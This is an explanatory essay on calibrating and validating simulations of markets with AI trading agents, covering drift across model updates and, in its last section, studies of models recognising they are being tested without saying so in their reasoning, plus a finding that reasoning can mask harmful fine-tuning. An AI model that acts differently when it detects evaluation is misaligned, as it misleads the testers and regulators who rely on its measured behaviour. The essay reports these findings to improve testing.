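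In *Simulation-Efficient Double-Flow Neural Posterior Estimation for Agent-Based Models*, Zhang, Li and Tang (2026) combined the two ideas by training one network to generate artificial summaries of simulation output and another to estimate parameters from both real and artificial summaries. In two versions of the Brock–Hommes market, this method needed 90 per cent fewer simulations than the standard neural method and could still give a lower average error. The results depended on the proportion of artificial data and the order of training. They could measure the error because the Brock–Hommes model is simple enough to have a likelihood formula to compare against, which a tester would not have for a large simulation of AI agents.

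Another way to reduce the number of simulation runs is to build the model so that a computer can calculate gradients, which describe how much the output changes when each parameter changes slightly. For a model with 100 parameters, one run then indicates which way to adjust all of them, whereas finding their effects without gradients takes at least 100 extra runs. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to models of company formation, foraging and an epidemic, and found that gradients made calibration more efficient.

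Gradients work badly with all-or-nothing choices. If an agent sells everything after a 4 per cent fall, moving its threshold to 4.01 per cent usually changes nothing, so the gradient is zero even though the threshold matters a great deal. Modellers can replace the jump with a smooth curve, but that may hide the sudden joint selling they are looking for. Quera-Bofarull and colleagues also found that gradients may be unreliable when a model's behaviour differs greatly from what averages over its agents would predict. With a language-model agent, a tester who receives only text replies cannot calculate gradients through the agent's decisions.

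### Two price rules that fit equally well

Faster methods do not help when the data contain too little information. Suppose two price rules both lower the price by 0.5 per cent for every 100 units sold, up to sales of 200. Beyond that, the steady rule continues at the same rate, while the kinked rule lowers the price by 2 per cent for every further 100:

| Total sales | Steady rule | Kinked rule |
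|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 200 | 1% | 1% |
| 300 | 1.5% | 3% |
| 400 | 2% | 5% |

If sales never exceeded 200 in the data, both rules predict the same price every day, so the simulated method of moments gives them the same distance from the data. A Bayesian who starts out thinking the rules equally likely will still think so after seeing the data, and ten more years of calm data would not change that. But a simulated sell-off of 400 units causes a price fall two and a half times as large under the kinked rule as under the other rule, before counting any further selling that the lower price sets off.

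One day of heavy selling could be far more informative. Suppose random daily moves follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent. For sales of 250, the kinked rule predicts a fall of 2 per cent and the steady rule predicts 1.25 per cent. If the fall is 2 per cent, the odds move to about 3 to 1 in favour of the kinked rule. If sales of 400 come with a fall of 5 per cent, the odds become about 66 million to 1. Random moves are larger in a real crisis, so the evidence would be weaker, but it would still be stronger than the evidence from years of quiet trading.

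The corporate bond market seems to have a similar kink. Daily trading in 2023 was typically about £1 billion, so little could be learned from ordinary prices about what happens once dealers have taken on £4 billion of bonds and want no more. The Bank of England found that limit by asking the dealers. It also found that prices beyond the limit would have to fall further than in its second round, but not how much further. Asking participants can therefore locate a kink that doesn't appear in data from calm markets, but it may not show how steeply prices fall beyond it.

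Parameters can also offset each other. If AI agents together sell 200 units after a 1 per cent price fall, there could be 100 agents selling 2 units each or 200 selling 1 each, and prices would be the same. But a limit of 1 unit per agent would halve the selling in the first case and have no effect in the second, so a model that fits the data perfectly could still be wrong about the effect of the rule a regulator wants to test.

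According to Quera-Bofarull and colleagues, several parameter settings often reproduce the same data. Platt found large flat areas in his distance measures, where very different parameters fitted about equally well. A tester should therefore keep every setting that fits and run the AI agents under each of them. If a position limit prevents a crash under the steady rule but not under the kinked one, the tester should report both results.

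### What a tester can measure before release

Part of calibration is easier with AI agents than with people. A tester can measure how much copies of an agent sell after price falls of different sizes, instead of inferring it from prices.

That measurement holds only for the instructions and account the tester gave the agent. Suppose that after a 1 per cent fall, a copy with cautious instructions sells 2 units and a copy with instructions to hunt for bargains buys 1. If 100 agents are split evenly, their net sales are 50 units. If 80 of them are cautious, net sales are 140. With a market depth of 100, the fire-sale ratio Ns/D is 0.5 in the first case and 1.4 in the second, so successive rounds of selling shrink in the first and grow in the second. Doubling the money each agent controls would double both ratios. Even with a perfect measurement of the agent, the tester therefore needs to know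 the mix of instructions and the size of the accounts to judge whether the market is stable.

Before release, nobody can observe the mix of agents, the instructions their owners will give them or the amounts they will control. Pilots and usage records could fill some of these gaps:

| Unknown | Where data could come from | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' instructions | A pilot, then the developer's usage records | Whether later customers resemble the pilot's volunteers |
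| Money and borrowing per agent | Brokers' account records | How much owners will commit once the pilot's limits end |
| Mix of agents from different developers | Records that an exchange or regulator collects from all of them | Agents that nobody has released yet |
| Price impact of heavy selling | Past crises and dealers' stated limits | How far prices fall once dealers stop buying |

Until such records exist, modellers have to use substitutes such as Kohli's figures on chatbot usage, but people may not trust their savings to the company whose chatbot they use.

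A small pilot cannot fill the last gap. If the full population would sell 400 units in a crisis, a pilot with 1 per cent of the money would sell 4, and the price would fall by 0.02 per cent under either price rule. A pilot is also unlikely to coincide with a crisis. It is mainly useful for showing what people tell their agents to do. The tester can then give those instructions to a much larger simulated population.

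A regulator could also adapt the Bank of England's exercise. It could send the same scenario to every firm that plans to deploy agents. Each firm would run its own agents on the scenario and send back their orders, and the regulator would add up the orders, calculate a new price and start another round. Firms would not have to reveal their models or instructions, and because agents answer within minutes, the exercise could run for hundreds of rounds instead of two. The regulator would still have to choose a rule for how orders change the price.

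Complex agents are a reason to keep the rest of the simulation simple at first. Choi and Choi (2026) warn in *Agent-Based modeling in financial markets* that a model combining elaborate agents, a detailed market and a complex network would be difficult to calibrate. A tester could start with the two price rules and vary the agents' total money. If the agents and everyone else together would sell fewer than 200 units even in the worst case, it doesn't matter which rule is right. If they could sell 400, the tester needs either evidence from a real period of heavy selling or a limit on the agents that keeps total sales within the range the data cover.

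## Validation: what would show that the simulation is right

A simulation can fit every calm day on record and still be wrong about a crash, as the steady and kinked price rules showed. Validation means checking whether a simulation is good enough for a stated purpose, ideally by testing it against data the modeller did not use to fit it. Choi and Choi complain that researchers often confuse validation with calibration, adjusting a model until it reproduces certain patterns and then calling it validated because it reproduces them.

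The evidence for a simulation can take five forms, from weakest to strongest:

1. Its agents behave plausibly.
2. Its output shows the same stylised facts, or statistical regularities, as real markets.
3. It reproduces a particular past episode.
4. It predicts data that the modeller held back from the fitting.
5. It predicts what happens when someone changes a rule.

### Plausible behaviour

Vidler and Walsh (2024), in *TraderTalk*, used GPT-4o mini to simulate conversations between two dealers in UK government bonds. One dealer needed to buy £10 million of bonds and the other to sell the same amount, so competent dealers would presumably trade almost every time. The simulated dealers traded in 5.7 per cent of 300 conversations. Vidler and Walsh consider this realistic because about 4.6 per cent of orders on the main US stock exchanges led to a trade in 2024.

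The comparison is weak because programs on electronic stock exchanges place and cancel huge numbers of orders, which has little to do with two dealers who want opposite sides of the same trade. The simulated dealers also seem to have been confused. Only 2.34 per cent of the conversations gave both dealers' starting positions correctly. In a simpler test, a dealer who was supposed to hold no bonds, and held none, correctly chose not to trade in only 60 per cent of runs. Vidler and Walsh present the work as a proof of concept and treat the variation as human-like, but a tester who counts mistakes as realism cannot tell a realistic agent from a broken one.

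### Stylised facts

In many markets, the chance of a price move larger than a given size is roughly inversely proportional to the cube of that size, so a move twice as large is about eight times as rare. Large moves also tend to follow other large moves. A 1999 model by Lux and Marchesi, in which some traders follow an asset's underlying value and others follow price trends, reproduces both patterns. Borsos and colleagues report that several order-book models from central banks and related institutions do too.

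These models meet the standard, but the standard is low. Choi and Choi count a matching pattern as validation only if the modeller did not tune the model to produce it. Even then, they call it weak evidence, because many different mechanisms can produce the same pattern.

### A past episode

Choi and Choi describe a model by Gao and colleagues of the US stock-index futures market, fitted to trading records accurate to the millisecond. When Gao and colleagues added one large selling program, the simulation reproduced the crash of 6 May 2010. The depth of the crash depended on how much dealers could hold, how aggressively the program sold, and how quickly traders who follow underlying value reacted.

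*Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models* (Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta, 2007) explains why reproducing one episode is not a strong test. It discusses a model of the computer industry whose builders used the history of IBM to choose its rules, then compared its output with the industry's history. Many combinations of settings can produce the same history. A run that matches may also be unusual for the model, and the real history may have been an unlikely outcome.

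A model of a crash also needs to show no crash when the real market had none. A tester could run it on ordinary days with large sell orders and count the simulated crashes. Without that check, a model that produces a crash whenever someone sells heavily would pass validation.

### Data held back from the fitting

In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (2023), Poledna, Miess and colleagues simulated the Austrian economy with one agent for every person and firm. They took most of the settings directly from official statistics. They ran the model 500 times from each of 39 starting quarters between 2010 and 2019, averaged each set of runs, and compared the forecasts with what happened over the next one to twelve quarters.

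They compared the model with three standard kinds of forecast. A VAR predicts several economic series at once from their recent values. An AR(1) is much simpler and predicts GDP growth only from growth in the previous quarter. A DSGE model, the type that central banks commonly use, derives its forecasts from the behaviour of households and firms that plan ahead. The table compares the typical errors in the GDP forecasts:

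| Forecast horizon | Agent-based model compared with VAR | Agent-based model compared with AR(1) | DSGE compared with AR(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 13.0% larger | 1.7% smaller | 1.1% smaller |
| 1 year | 25.6% smaller | 5.5% larger | 8.2% larger |
| 2 years | 46.0% smaller | 3.4% larger | 2.0% larger |
| 3 years | 49.2% smaller | 2.7% larger | 3.7% smaller |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The large gains over the VAR are also less impressive than they look, because the VAR forecast poorly. At three years, its typical error was about 5.8 per cent of GDP, compared with about 2.9 per cent for the very simple AR(1). The agent-based model halved the VAR's error but only matched the AR(1)'s, possibly because its simulated firms and households use AR(1) rules themselves to predict growth.

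Poledna and colleagues' agent-based model of Austria's economy matched the standard forecasting models. This was an achievement, because critics had long said that agent-based models could not forecast at all. But the researchers used revised statistics that a forecaster would not have had at the time. Austria's tables of trade between industries, for example, appear four to five years late. The test period also left out the 2008 crash and the pandemic.

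Later models have had mixed results. Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti (2025), in *Scaling and forecasting in a data-driven agent-based model*, adapted the approach to Italy, and their model forecast about as well as basic statistical models. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) extended it to 38 countries, and its forecasts beat those of both the AR(1) and the model by Poledna and colleagues.

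Simulated financial markets have much less evidence of this kind. Of the six studies Choi and Choi grade as examples, only the Austrian model had predicted data held back from the fitting. Kårvik and colleagues' currency market had not. Choi and Choi point out that markets are especially hard to predict because traders who notice a profitable pattern exploit it until it disappears.

### The effect of an intervention

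A model can forecast well without representing causes correctly. The AR(1) model predicted Austrian GDP about as well as the agent-based model, but it contains no firms or workers, so nobody could use it to simulate the government closing restaurants. Poledna and colleagues used their agent-based model to simulate the COVID-19 lockdowns, and the results were close to the forecasts of Austria's main forecasting institutions. This only partly supports the model's account of causes, because nobody could observe Austria with the same epidemic and no lockdown.

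The predictions about market rules have even less support. Kårvik and colleagues simulated circuit breakers and Kohli simulated varied risk rules, but neither study compared its predictions with the effects of a real rule change.

Direct validation is possible for rules that an authority can apply at random. If an exchange introduces a rule for some randomly chosen shares, the other shares show roughly what would have happened without it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission ran an experiment like this in 2005, when it suspended some restrictions on short selling for about 1,000 shares and kept them for others. Choi and Choi say that direct validation is impossible because nobody can see what would have happened under a different policy, but that is too pessimistic about rules like these. They recommend checking whether a model reproduces the effects of past policies and whether its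 conclusions hold when its assumptions change.

### Do modellers have too much freedom?

Economists have argued for decades about whether the usual evidence for agent-based models means much. The main criticism is that a modeller with enough free choices can match almost anything. Suppose a model has ten settings with five possible values each, which makes about 9.8 million versions. If each of four stylised facts appears by luck in one version in ten, and the facts are independent, about 980 versions will show all four, and the modeller needs to find only one of them.

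Windrum and colleagues, who are agent-based modellers themselves, develop this criticism. They warn that a model with too many settings can produce any result and so explains very little. They also point to a well-known 1982 model of economic growth in which firms search for better technology by trial and error. It reproduces the paths of output, capital, labour and wages, but so do conventional growth models with completely different assumptions about how firms behave.

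Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues (2017), in *Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance*, add that agent-based modellers have no agreed rules for how people behave, so each has to choose their own. Conventional models limit this freedom by assuming that people make the best possible decisions. That assumption may be false, but it leaves fewer ways to adjust a model until it fits the data.

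One answer is to use a harder test, such as a method by Lamperti, described by Fagiolo and colleagues, that compares the order of events as well as averages. It turns each series into a string of symbols for low and high values, counts how often each short sequence occurs, and measures how much the real and simulated counts differ. Lamperti tested it on artificial data by checking how often it identified the model that had produced them. When the models were random walks with a steady drift, it succeeded in 92 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent for a method that matched only the variance. When volatility changed partway through, as it does in a crisis, it succeeded in only 67 per cent.

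In *A Method for Agent-Based Models Validation*, Guerini and Moneta instead compare the causal links in real and simulated data. They fit the same kind of statistical model to both, use an algorithm to infer which variables drive which others, and check whether the results agree. This is closer to what a regulator needs, since a rule works by changing a cause. But the algorithm relies on assumptions to infer causes from statistical patterns, so it can't replace an experiment.

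In the 2019 version of their chapter, Fagiolo and colleagues call for more formal hypothesis tests, especially of whether a model settles into the same long-run behaviour whatever its starting conditions. This matters for AI agents because, in *Machine Spirits*, repeated runs of the same mix of language models ended very differently. If a simulation can settle into several outcomes, a close match between one of them and history is little evidence about the others.

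### Fit for a purpose, and the lesson of 2008

Defenders also argue that a model need only suit its purpose. Choi and Choi say nobody should reject an explanatory model just because it cannot forecast. Moss (2008) replies directly to Windrum and colleagues in *Alternative Approaches to the Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models*. Moss places models on a spectrum from theory-driven to evidence-driven and argues that different models need different standards.

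This defence is reasonable, but it can excuse almost any model if the modeller states the purpose vaguely. A referee of the 2007 paper suggested a more precise version, which Windrum and colleagues report in a note. Validation succeeds if every model that is consistent with the observations leads to the same answer to the policy question. For example, if a position limit prevents a crash under both the steady and the kinked price rule, the regulator does not need to know which rule is right.

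The defenders also argue that the rival methods failed when they were most needed. Dosi and Roventini (2019), in *More is Different ... and Complex! The Case for Agent-Based Macroeconomics*, criticise conventional models for representing the whole economy with one rational decision-maker, which leaves out the problem of coordinating many people. Hommes and Poledna (2026), in *Forecasting economic crises*, note that standard models failed to predict the 2008 crisis. They find that an agent-based model of the euro area predicts the start of the recession without an outside shock and forecasts better than the benchmark models.

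That is much stronger evidence than a list of stylised facts, but Hommes and Poledna circulated a working paper on the model in 2023, long after the crisis. They could keep later data out of the model's settings, but they already knew what had happened when they chose what to include, and no statistical method can remove that weakness. The conventional models have improved too. Poledna and colleagues cite evidence that DSGE models which include financial problems forecast better than others during financial distress, though worse in calm periods.

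The failure of other models in 2008 is a good reason to try agent-based models, but it does not validate any particular one. The critics are right that matching stylised facts is too easy a test. The best reply is to forecast something that has not happened yet, so the modeller cannot rely on hindsight.

### Do language-model agents behave like people?

Language models have restarted the argument. Their supporters hope to avoid the arbitrary rules that critics dislike, because a model trained on human writing may have already learned how people behave. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed social simulations that use such agents and found that many relied entirely on someone's judgement that the agents seemed believable. Even the most careful studies did not adequately show that the simulation represented the real system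 well enough for its purpose. Larooij and Törnberg expect language models to make the old problems worse, partly because it is hard to trace an outcome to a cause inside the model.

Language models have traded differently from people in direct comparisons. Henning and colleagues tested them in a laboratory market where human traders are known to produce bubbles and crashes. The models mostly kept the price near the asset's true value, and their strategies varied less than people's do. In Hansen and Lee's trading game, the models followed their own information more often than finance professionals did. A simulation that uses such agents could make a market look calmer than it would be with human traders.

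Language models resemble people more closely in some experiments. Choi and Choi cite one in which ChatGPT showed a concern for fairness and a preference for the status quo, both common in people. In another, language models, like people, were more likely to accept a share of a sum of money when the share was larger. They call these results suggestive but not definitive, and recommend running rule-based agents as a baseline and treating language models as an exploratory addition.

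Vidler and Walsh give a different reason for using a language model. Dealers in government bonds negotiate privately and publish little data, so a modeller has few records from which to write a rule and can use a language model instead. This is a fair reason, but the same lack of data makes the result hard to check. The modeller would still need some evidence from real dealers, such as recorded conversations or answers to a survey like the Bank of England's.

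### Running the real agent

An AI agent that a company plans to deploy does not need to resemble a person. Running a copy of the agent in the simulation removes the need to invent a rule for its behavior, but only for that agent and only under the conditions tested.

Suppose a tester finds that 100 copies of an agent together sell 100 units after a 1 per cent price fall, and that selling 200 units lowers the price by 1 per cent. The fire-sale ratio from the agents alone is 0.5. If human traders buy 60 units after such a fall, net selling drops to 40 and the ratio to 0.2. If they panic and sell 120 units, net selling rises to 220 and the ratio to 1.1, so each round of selling is larger than the last. Even with a perfect measurement of the agent, the tester cannot know whether the market is stable without also knowing how human traders respond.

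The same doubt applies to other firms' agents and to how far prices fall once dealers stop buying. These gaps can also change how the tested agent behaves, because it responds to what the simulation shows it. If the simulated people are too calm, prices may never fall far enough for the agent to sell everything. The wording of the news matters too, as it did for Li and Bandyopadhyay's Mistral agents. An agent may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

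Each part of the simulation therefore needs its own evidence:

| Part of the simulation | What running the real agent settles | What the tester still needs |
|---|---|---|
| The tested agent | How it acts with the given instructions, tools and account | Owners' real instructions and account sizes |
| Human traders | Nothing | Trading records, experiments or surveys |
| Other firms' agents | Nothing | Copies, a joint trial, or a wide range of assumptions |
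| Price reactions | Nothing | Data from heavy selling, and dealers' limits |

If the tester cannot get that evidence, the referee's criterion still applies, and the answer must be the same under every combination of assumptions that fits what is known.

### Recording predictions before a limited rollout

A developer could test the simulation by using it to forecast what the agent will do, then releasing the agent to a small group and comparing the results with the forecast. Choi and Choi advise modellers to set aside test data before calibration. Data collected after the forecast are even better, since nobody can have fitted the model to them.

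Suppose a company plans a rollout to 2,000 customers. If their agents could trade thousands of shares, they would hardly affect any of them. The company could instead limit the agents to 30 less-traded shares, chosen at random from 60 similar ones. The agents might then make up a noticeable part of trading in those 30, and the other 30 would provide a comparison. The test could go as follows:

1. **Record the forecasts.** Before the rollout, the company gives the exchange or regulator a dated copy of the simulation, the exact version of the agent, every group of settings that fits the existing data, and the forecasts from each.
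2. **Predict things that a small rollout can show.** These could include how much the agents sell in the hour after a 1 per cent fall, how closely their orders are correlated, and how market depth changes in the 30 shares. Each forecast needs a range or a probability, so that the company cannot call every outcome a success.
3. **Include simple rivals.** One rival forecast could be that the agents will do what they did the week before. Another could come from the same simulation with rule-based agents. The Austrian study shows why this matters, since the agent-based model looked impressive beside the VAR but not beside the AR(1).
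4. **Change a rule at random.** Half the customers' agents get a limit on how much they can sell in an hour, and the company predicts how much less they will sell. This tests the effect of an intervention on the agents' orders. To test its effect on prices, the company would have to apply the limit in some shares and not in others, because agents with and without it would otherwise trade in the same market.
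5. **Score the forecasts.** Someone outside the team that built the simulation compares all the forecasts with the results, using a method that the company and the regulator agreed in advance.

A simple way to score a probability is to subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and square the difference. Lower scores are better. Suppose the simulation gives an 80 per cent chance that more than a fifth of the agents will sell within an hour of a 1 per cent fall, while a simple rival model gives 50 per cent. If this happens after 38 of 50 such falls, the simulation's average score is 0.184 and the rival's is 0.25. A forecast of 95 per cent would have scored 0.219, worse than the simulation, because the method penalises overconfidence.

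If all 50 falls happened on five turbulent days, the agents may have been reacting to the same few pieces of news, and the evidence would be closer to five tests than to 50. The rollout should therefore last until it covers enough separate days. The company should also report every forecast it recorded, because a few out of 20 will probably be right by luck.

If the simulation forecasts the first rollout badly, the company can correct it, but the results of that rollout then become calibration data. Only new forecasts for a second, larger rollout can validate the corrected version. Expanding in stages would also test whether the simulation can predict the effect of adding agents, which the company needs to know before a full release.

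Concentrating the agents in a few shares exposes other investors in those shares to some of the risk, so the exchange would need to be able to stop the agents quickly. Less-traded shares may also react differently from those of large companies, so the results may not apply to other shares.

A rollout in calm conditions would still not show how the agents act in a crash. The company could partly test this by running a second copy of each customer's agent with the same instructions and holdings, showing it a severe simulated fall in prices, and recording its orders without sending them to the market. This would show how much the agents try to sell under real customers' instructions. The company could learn how much other traders would buy only from a real fall, so it should also record its forecast of that buying and score it when a fall comes.

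## Agents that adapt: learning, model updates and behaviour under test

A forecast recorded before a rollout describes the agents as they were when the company ran the simulation. By the time prices fall, the agents may behave differently because a regulator has changed the rules, because they have learned from each other, or because a developer has replaced the model they run on. They may also have behaved unusually in the simulation because they recognised it as a test.

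### When a new rule changes behaviour

Economic models in the 1970s predicted the next state of the economy from its current state, the government's policy and a set of fixed numbers θ, which described how people and firms behave. To predict the effects of a new policy, economists changed the policy in the model but kept the θ they had estimated from past data. Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that this could not work because people base their decisions partly on what they expect the policy to be, so a new policy changes θ as well. A model that has forecast well for years under one policy can therefore be badly wrong about another.

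In an invented example, ten funds each sell 40 units once the price has fallen 7 per cent in a day, and never sooner. Every 200 units sold lowers the price by 1 per cent. A regulator considers a circuit breaker that stops trading for the day after a 7 per cent fall, and simulates it using the funds' past behaviour. The rule looks excellent in the simulation, because nobody sells after a 5 per cent fall, and after a 7 per cent fall trading stops before the funds can lower the price further.

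But under the new rule, a fund that waits for a 7 per cent fall can't sell at all that day. If the funds start selling at 5 per cent instead, their 400 units lower the price by another 2 per cent, which sets off the circuit breaker and closes the market. Without those sales, the fall would have ended at 5 per cent. The traders in the simulated currency market could not react this way.

Lucas estimated how large such errors could be, using the example of a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The standard method assumed that firms expected the credit to be permanent. If they expect it to end soon, they buy earlier to claim it. Lucas calculated that a credit that is absent for five years on average and then available for one would have about 4.5 times the effect estimated by the standard method. For a frequent but always brief credit, the ratio was about seven. He expected the 4.5 ratio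 to be somewhat smaller in a model with more realistic delays.

He proposed studying announced, well-understood rules, because outsiders can predict how people will respond to a policy only when they and those people understand it the same way. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* describes one way to do this with an existing model, by letting people's expectations change inside the simulation and assuming that they form them rationally.

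With AI agents, a tester can drop that assumption and simply tell copies of the agent about the new rule. But this solves only part of the problem:

- The agents may need experience of the rule before they settle on a response, and the result then depends on how they learn, as it did for the Q-learning investors in the redemption game.
- The agents' owners can respond too. A customer who reads about the circuit breaker might tell an agent to sell earlier, and the tester would have to guess how many will.
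- Regulators also react to events. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, notes that other economists had turned Lucas's argument against his own method, and proposes modelling how policymakers choose. If agents expect a regulator to tighten a limit after a bad month, a simulation with a fixed limit leaves out something they respond to.

Lucas thought people would usually adapt slowly to a new rule, so an old model might remain useful for a while. But an AI agent could change its orders as soon as the rule appears in its instructions.

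### When agents learn from one another

Even if the rules stay the same, agents that learn keep changing the conditions for everyone else. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied two players learning rock–paper–scissors. Each player has a probability x<sub>i</sub> of choosing move i, which changes at the rate

x<sub>i</sub> × (payoff from move i − the player's average payoff).

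Moves that do better than average become more common. In equilibrium, both players choose each move a third of the time, but the learning players never settled there.

When a tie was worth nothing, the players' strategies went round in regular patterns. Sato and colleagues then made each tie a small gain for one player and an equal loss for the other. Some starting points still led to regular patterns, but others led to chaos, in which tiny differences grow until the paths no longer resemble each other. With a win worth 1 and a tie worth 0.25, three of the five starting points they list led to chaos. In the most chaotic case, small differences grew by about 5 per cent per unit of the model's time. At that rate, an error of one part in a million would make a forecast useless after about 280 units.

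Galla and Farmer (2013), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, looked at whether this is typical of games with many possible moves. They generated two-player games at random, giving each player 50 moves in their simulations. The players chose between moves with the formula that Brock–Hommes traders use to choose between strategies, but with a running score in place of recent profit. After each step,

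new score = (1 − α) × old score + average payoff from the move,

where α measures how quickly the players forget.

When players forgot quickly and one player's gain was close to the other's loss, they usually settled on fixed strategies. When they had long memories and their payoffs were unrelated, their strategies tended to cycle or become chaotic. Under another range of conditions, their strategies had a huge number of possible resting points. In one chaotic run that Galla and Farmer describe, a move's probability could fall as low as 10<sup>−72</sup> between bursts in which the player used it often. A tester could watch such a player for a long time without seeing a move that later became common.

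*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) found that the range of conditions in which players reliably settle into stable strategies shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows. This is a reason to worry about instability in markets, but not a forecast for any particular market, because the games had random payoffs and the players knew what payoff every move would have brought. A language-model agent may learn only from notes in its memory, so a tester would have to measure how quickly it forgets and how strongly it reacts.

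Some properties of a game are predictable even when individual paths are not. Galla and Farmer could estimate in advance whether a game would settle or become chaotic. They based the estimate on the players' memory, how strongly the players responded to scores, and how closely their payoffs were related. In Sato and colleagues' game, every path had the same average payoff as the equilibrium, although the payoff at a single step could be far from that average.

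Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* for a very large population choosing between two resources, each of which costs more to use as it gets busier. Fast learning typically led to chaos. The share of the population using each resource, averaged over time, still approached its equilibrium value, but an individual agent's average behaviour might not, and the total cost was higher than at equilibrium.

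The average wait rises when agents swing between two identical computer systems whose waiting times are proportional to their loads. Suppose everyone waits 0.5 minutes when half the agents use each system. If the first system's share alternates between 20 and 80 per cent, its average share is still half. But at any moment 80 per cent of the agents wait 0.8 minutes and the other 20 per cent wait 0.2, so the average wait is 0.68 minutes, or 36 per cent longer. A tester who checked only the average load would miss this increase.

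The same caution applies to prices, because a fire sale does its damage in the worst hours, and an agent that runs out of money will have left the market before the average price recovers. A tester can start many runs from almost identical conditions and report the range of losses and how often the agents' behaviour settles. Slower learning may make a population more stable, since the one Bielawski and colleagues studied became unstable when its agents adapted too quickly.

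Galla and Farmer's results give another reason not to rely on stylised facts for validation. Their chaotic games produced bursts of volatility and frequent extreme changes, much like financial markets, even though the games contained no assets or prices. A simulated market can therefore match these patterns just because its agents are learning in a complicated environment.

### When a developer replaces the model

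Developers now release new models faster than anyone can run a careful pilot. According to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), the model Google released on 18 November was its fourth in seven weeks. It produced text almost twice as fast as Gemini 4 Carbon, released three weeks earlier. This difference could matter even if both models made identical decisions, because gaps in speed caused the crashes in the simulated currency market.

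Agents' decisions can also change a great deal between models from the same developer. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do best together by cooperating but each gains by betraying the other. Cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 per cent with GPT-5 Mini and 1.5 per cent with GPT-5 Nano. With Google's models, it rose from 8.3 per cent with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash. The models' ability to coordinate varied much less.

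Size explains part of the OpenAI decline, because Nano models are smaller than Mini ones and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time. Still, nobody could have inferred the direction of these changes from the version numbers. Other updates change little. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that Claude 4.6 closely matched the cooperation pattern of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

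A model update can reverse an effect. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) asked models to approve a choice, either neutrally or with "right?" at the end to suggest that the user wanted agreement. With "right?", early GPT models agreed 4 percentage points more often, while recent ones agreed 28 points less often. Claude models went from 7 points more to 32 points less. If agents respond to confident messages from other agents in the same way, a herding test on an old version could predict the wrong direction of influence for a new one.

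A model's behaviour can change even when its version does not, because the provider can change the software around it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested a fixed version of a model in June and again in August. One component of its yes-no bias halved while another stayed the same, and the model began refusing two questions it had answered in June.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a more extreme case. The measured strength of coupling between a GPT-4o evaluator and the agents it judged averaged 1.176 in May 2026 but was exactly zero in all eight repeats in June, with the same protocol and named model version. The researchers attribute the change to an unannounced model update. The zeros might also come from a small change in how the model formats its replies, but such a change could be just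 as disruptive for a trading agent.

A developer can check each update by running the old and new versions on the same saved situations. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of drift, the probability that the two versions choose different types of action:

D = P(old choice ≠ new choice).

It recommends using a permanent set of test cases and a fresh one. Model outputs also vary by chance, so the developer should run the old version twice. If the results of those two runs differ in 6 per cent of cases, and the old and new versions differ in 15 per cent, chance alone probably does not explain the difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses a similar check and also recommends stating how large a change the test could have missed.

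Kaplan found that reasoning can hide the effects of training on a model's behaviour. He trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied the share that was harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour looked normal even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A trading firm might shorten an agent's reasoning to save time, so a tester should run the simulation both with the reasoning setting that customers will use and with reasoning off.

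A small change in each agent's behaviour can have a large effect across a population. Suppose 100 agents trade in a market where selling 200 units lowers the price by 1 per cent. After a 1 per cent fall, each agent running the old version has a 40 per cent chance of selling 4 units, and the new version raises that chance to 49 per cent. Average sales rise from 160 to 196 units, and the fire-sale ratio rises from 0.8 to 0.98. The drift measure D would not detect a version that sold 8 units instead of 4, because both actions are sales. The developer therefore has to measure the amounts and rerun the market simulation. Other companies' updates can also change the result, and the developer may learn of them only after release.

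### When agents recognise the test

Some models can tell that they are in a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real interaction, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three main companies did better than its predecessors. The records came from chats and agent tasks such as coding, so these scores don't measure how well a trading agent would recognise a simulated market.

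A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied represented test prompts and ordinary prompts differently inside the network. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes results from the UK's AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent. But the share of cases in which the model mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent. A tester who searched the agents' written reasoning for suspicion would have concluded that Opus 4.6 recognised tests less often than Opus 4.5.

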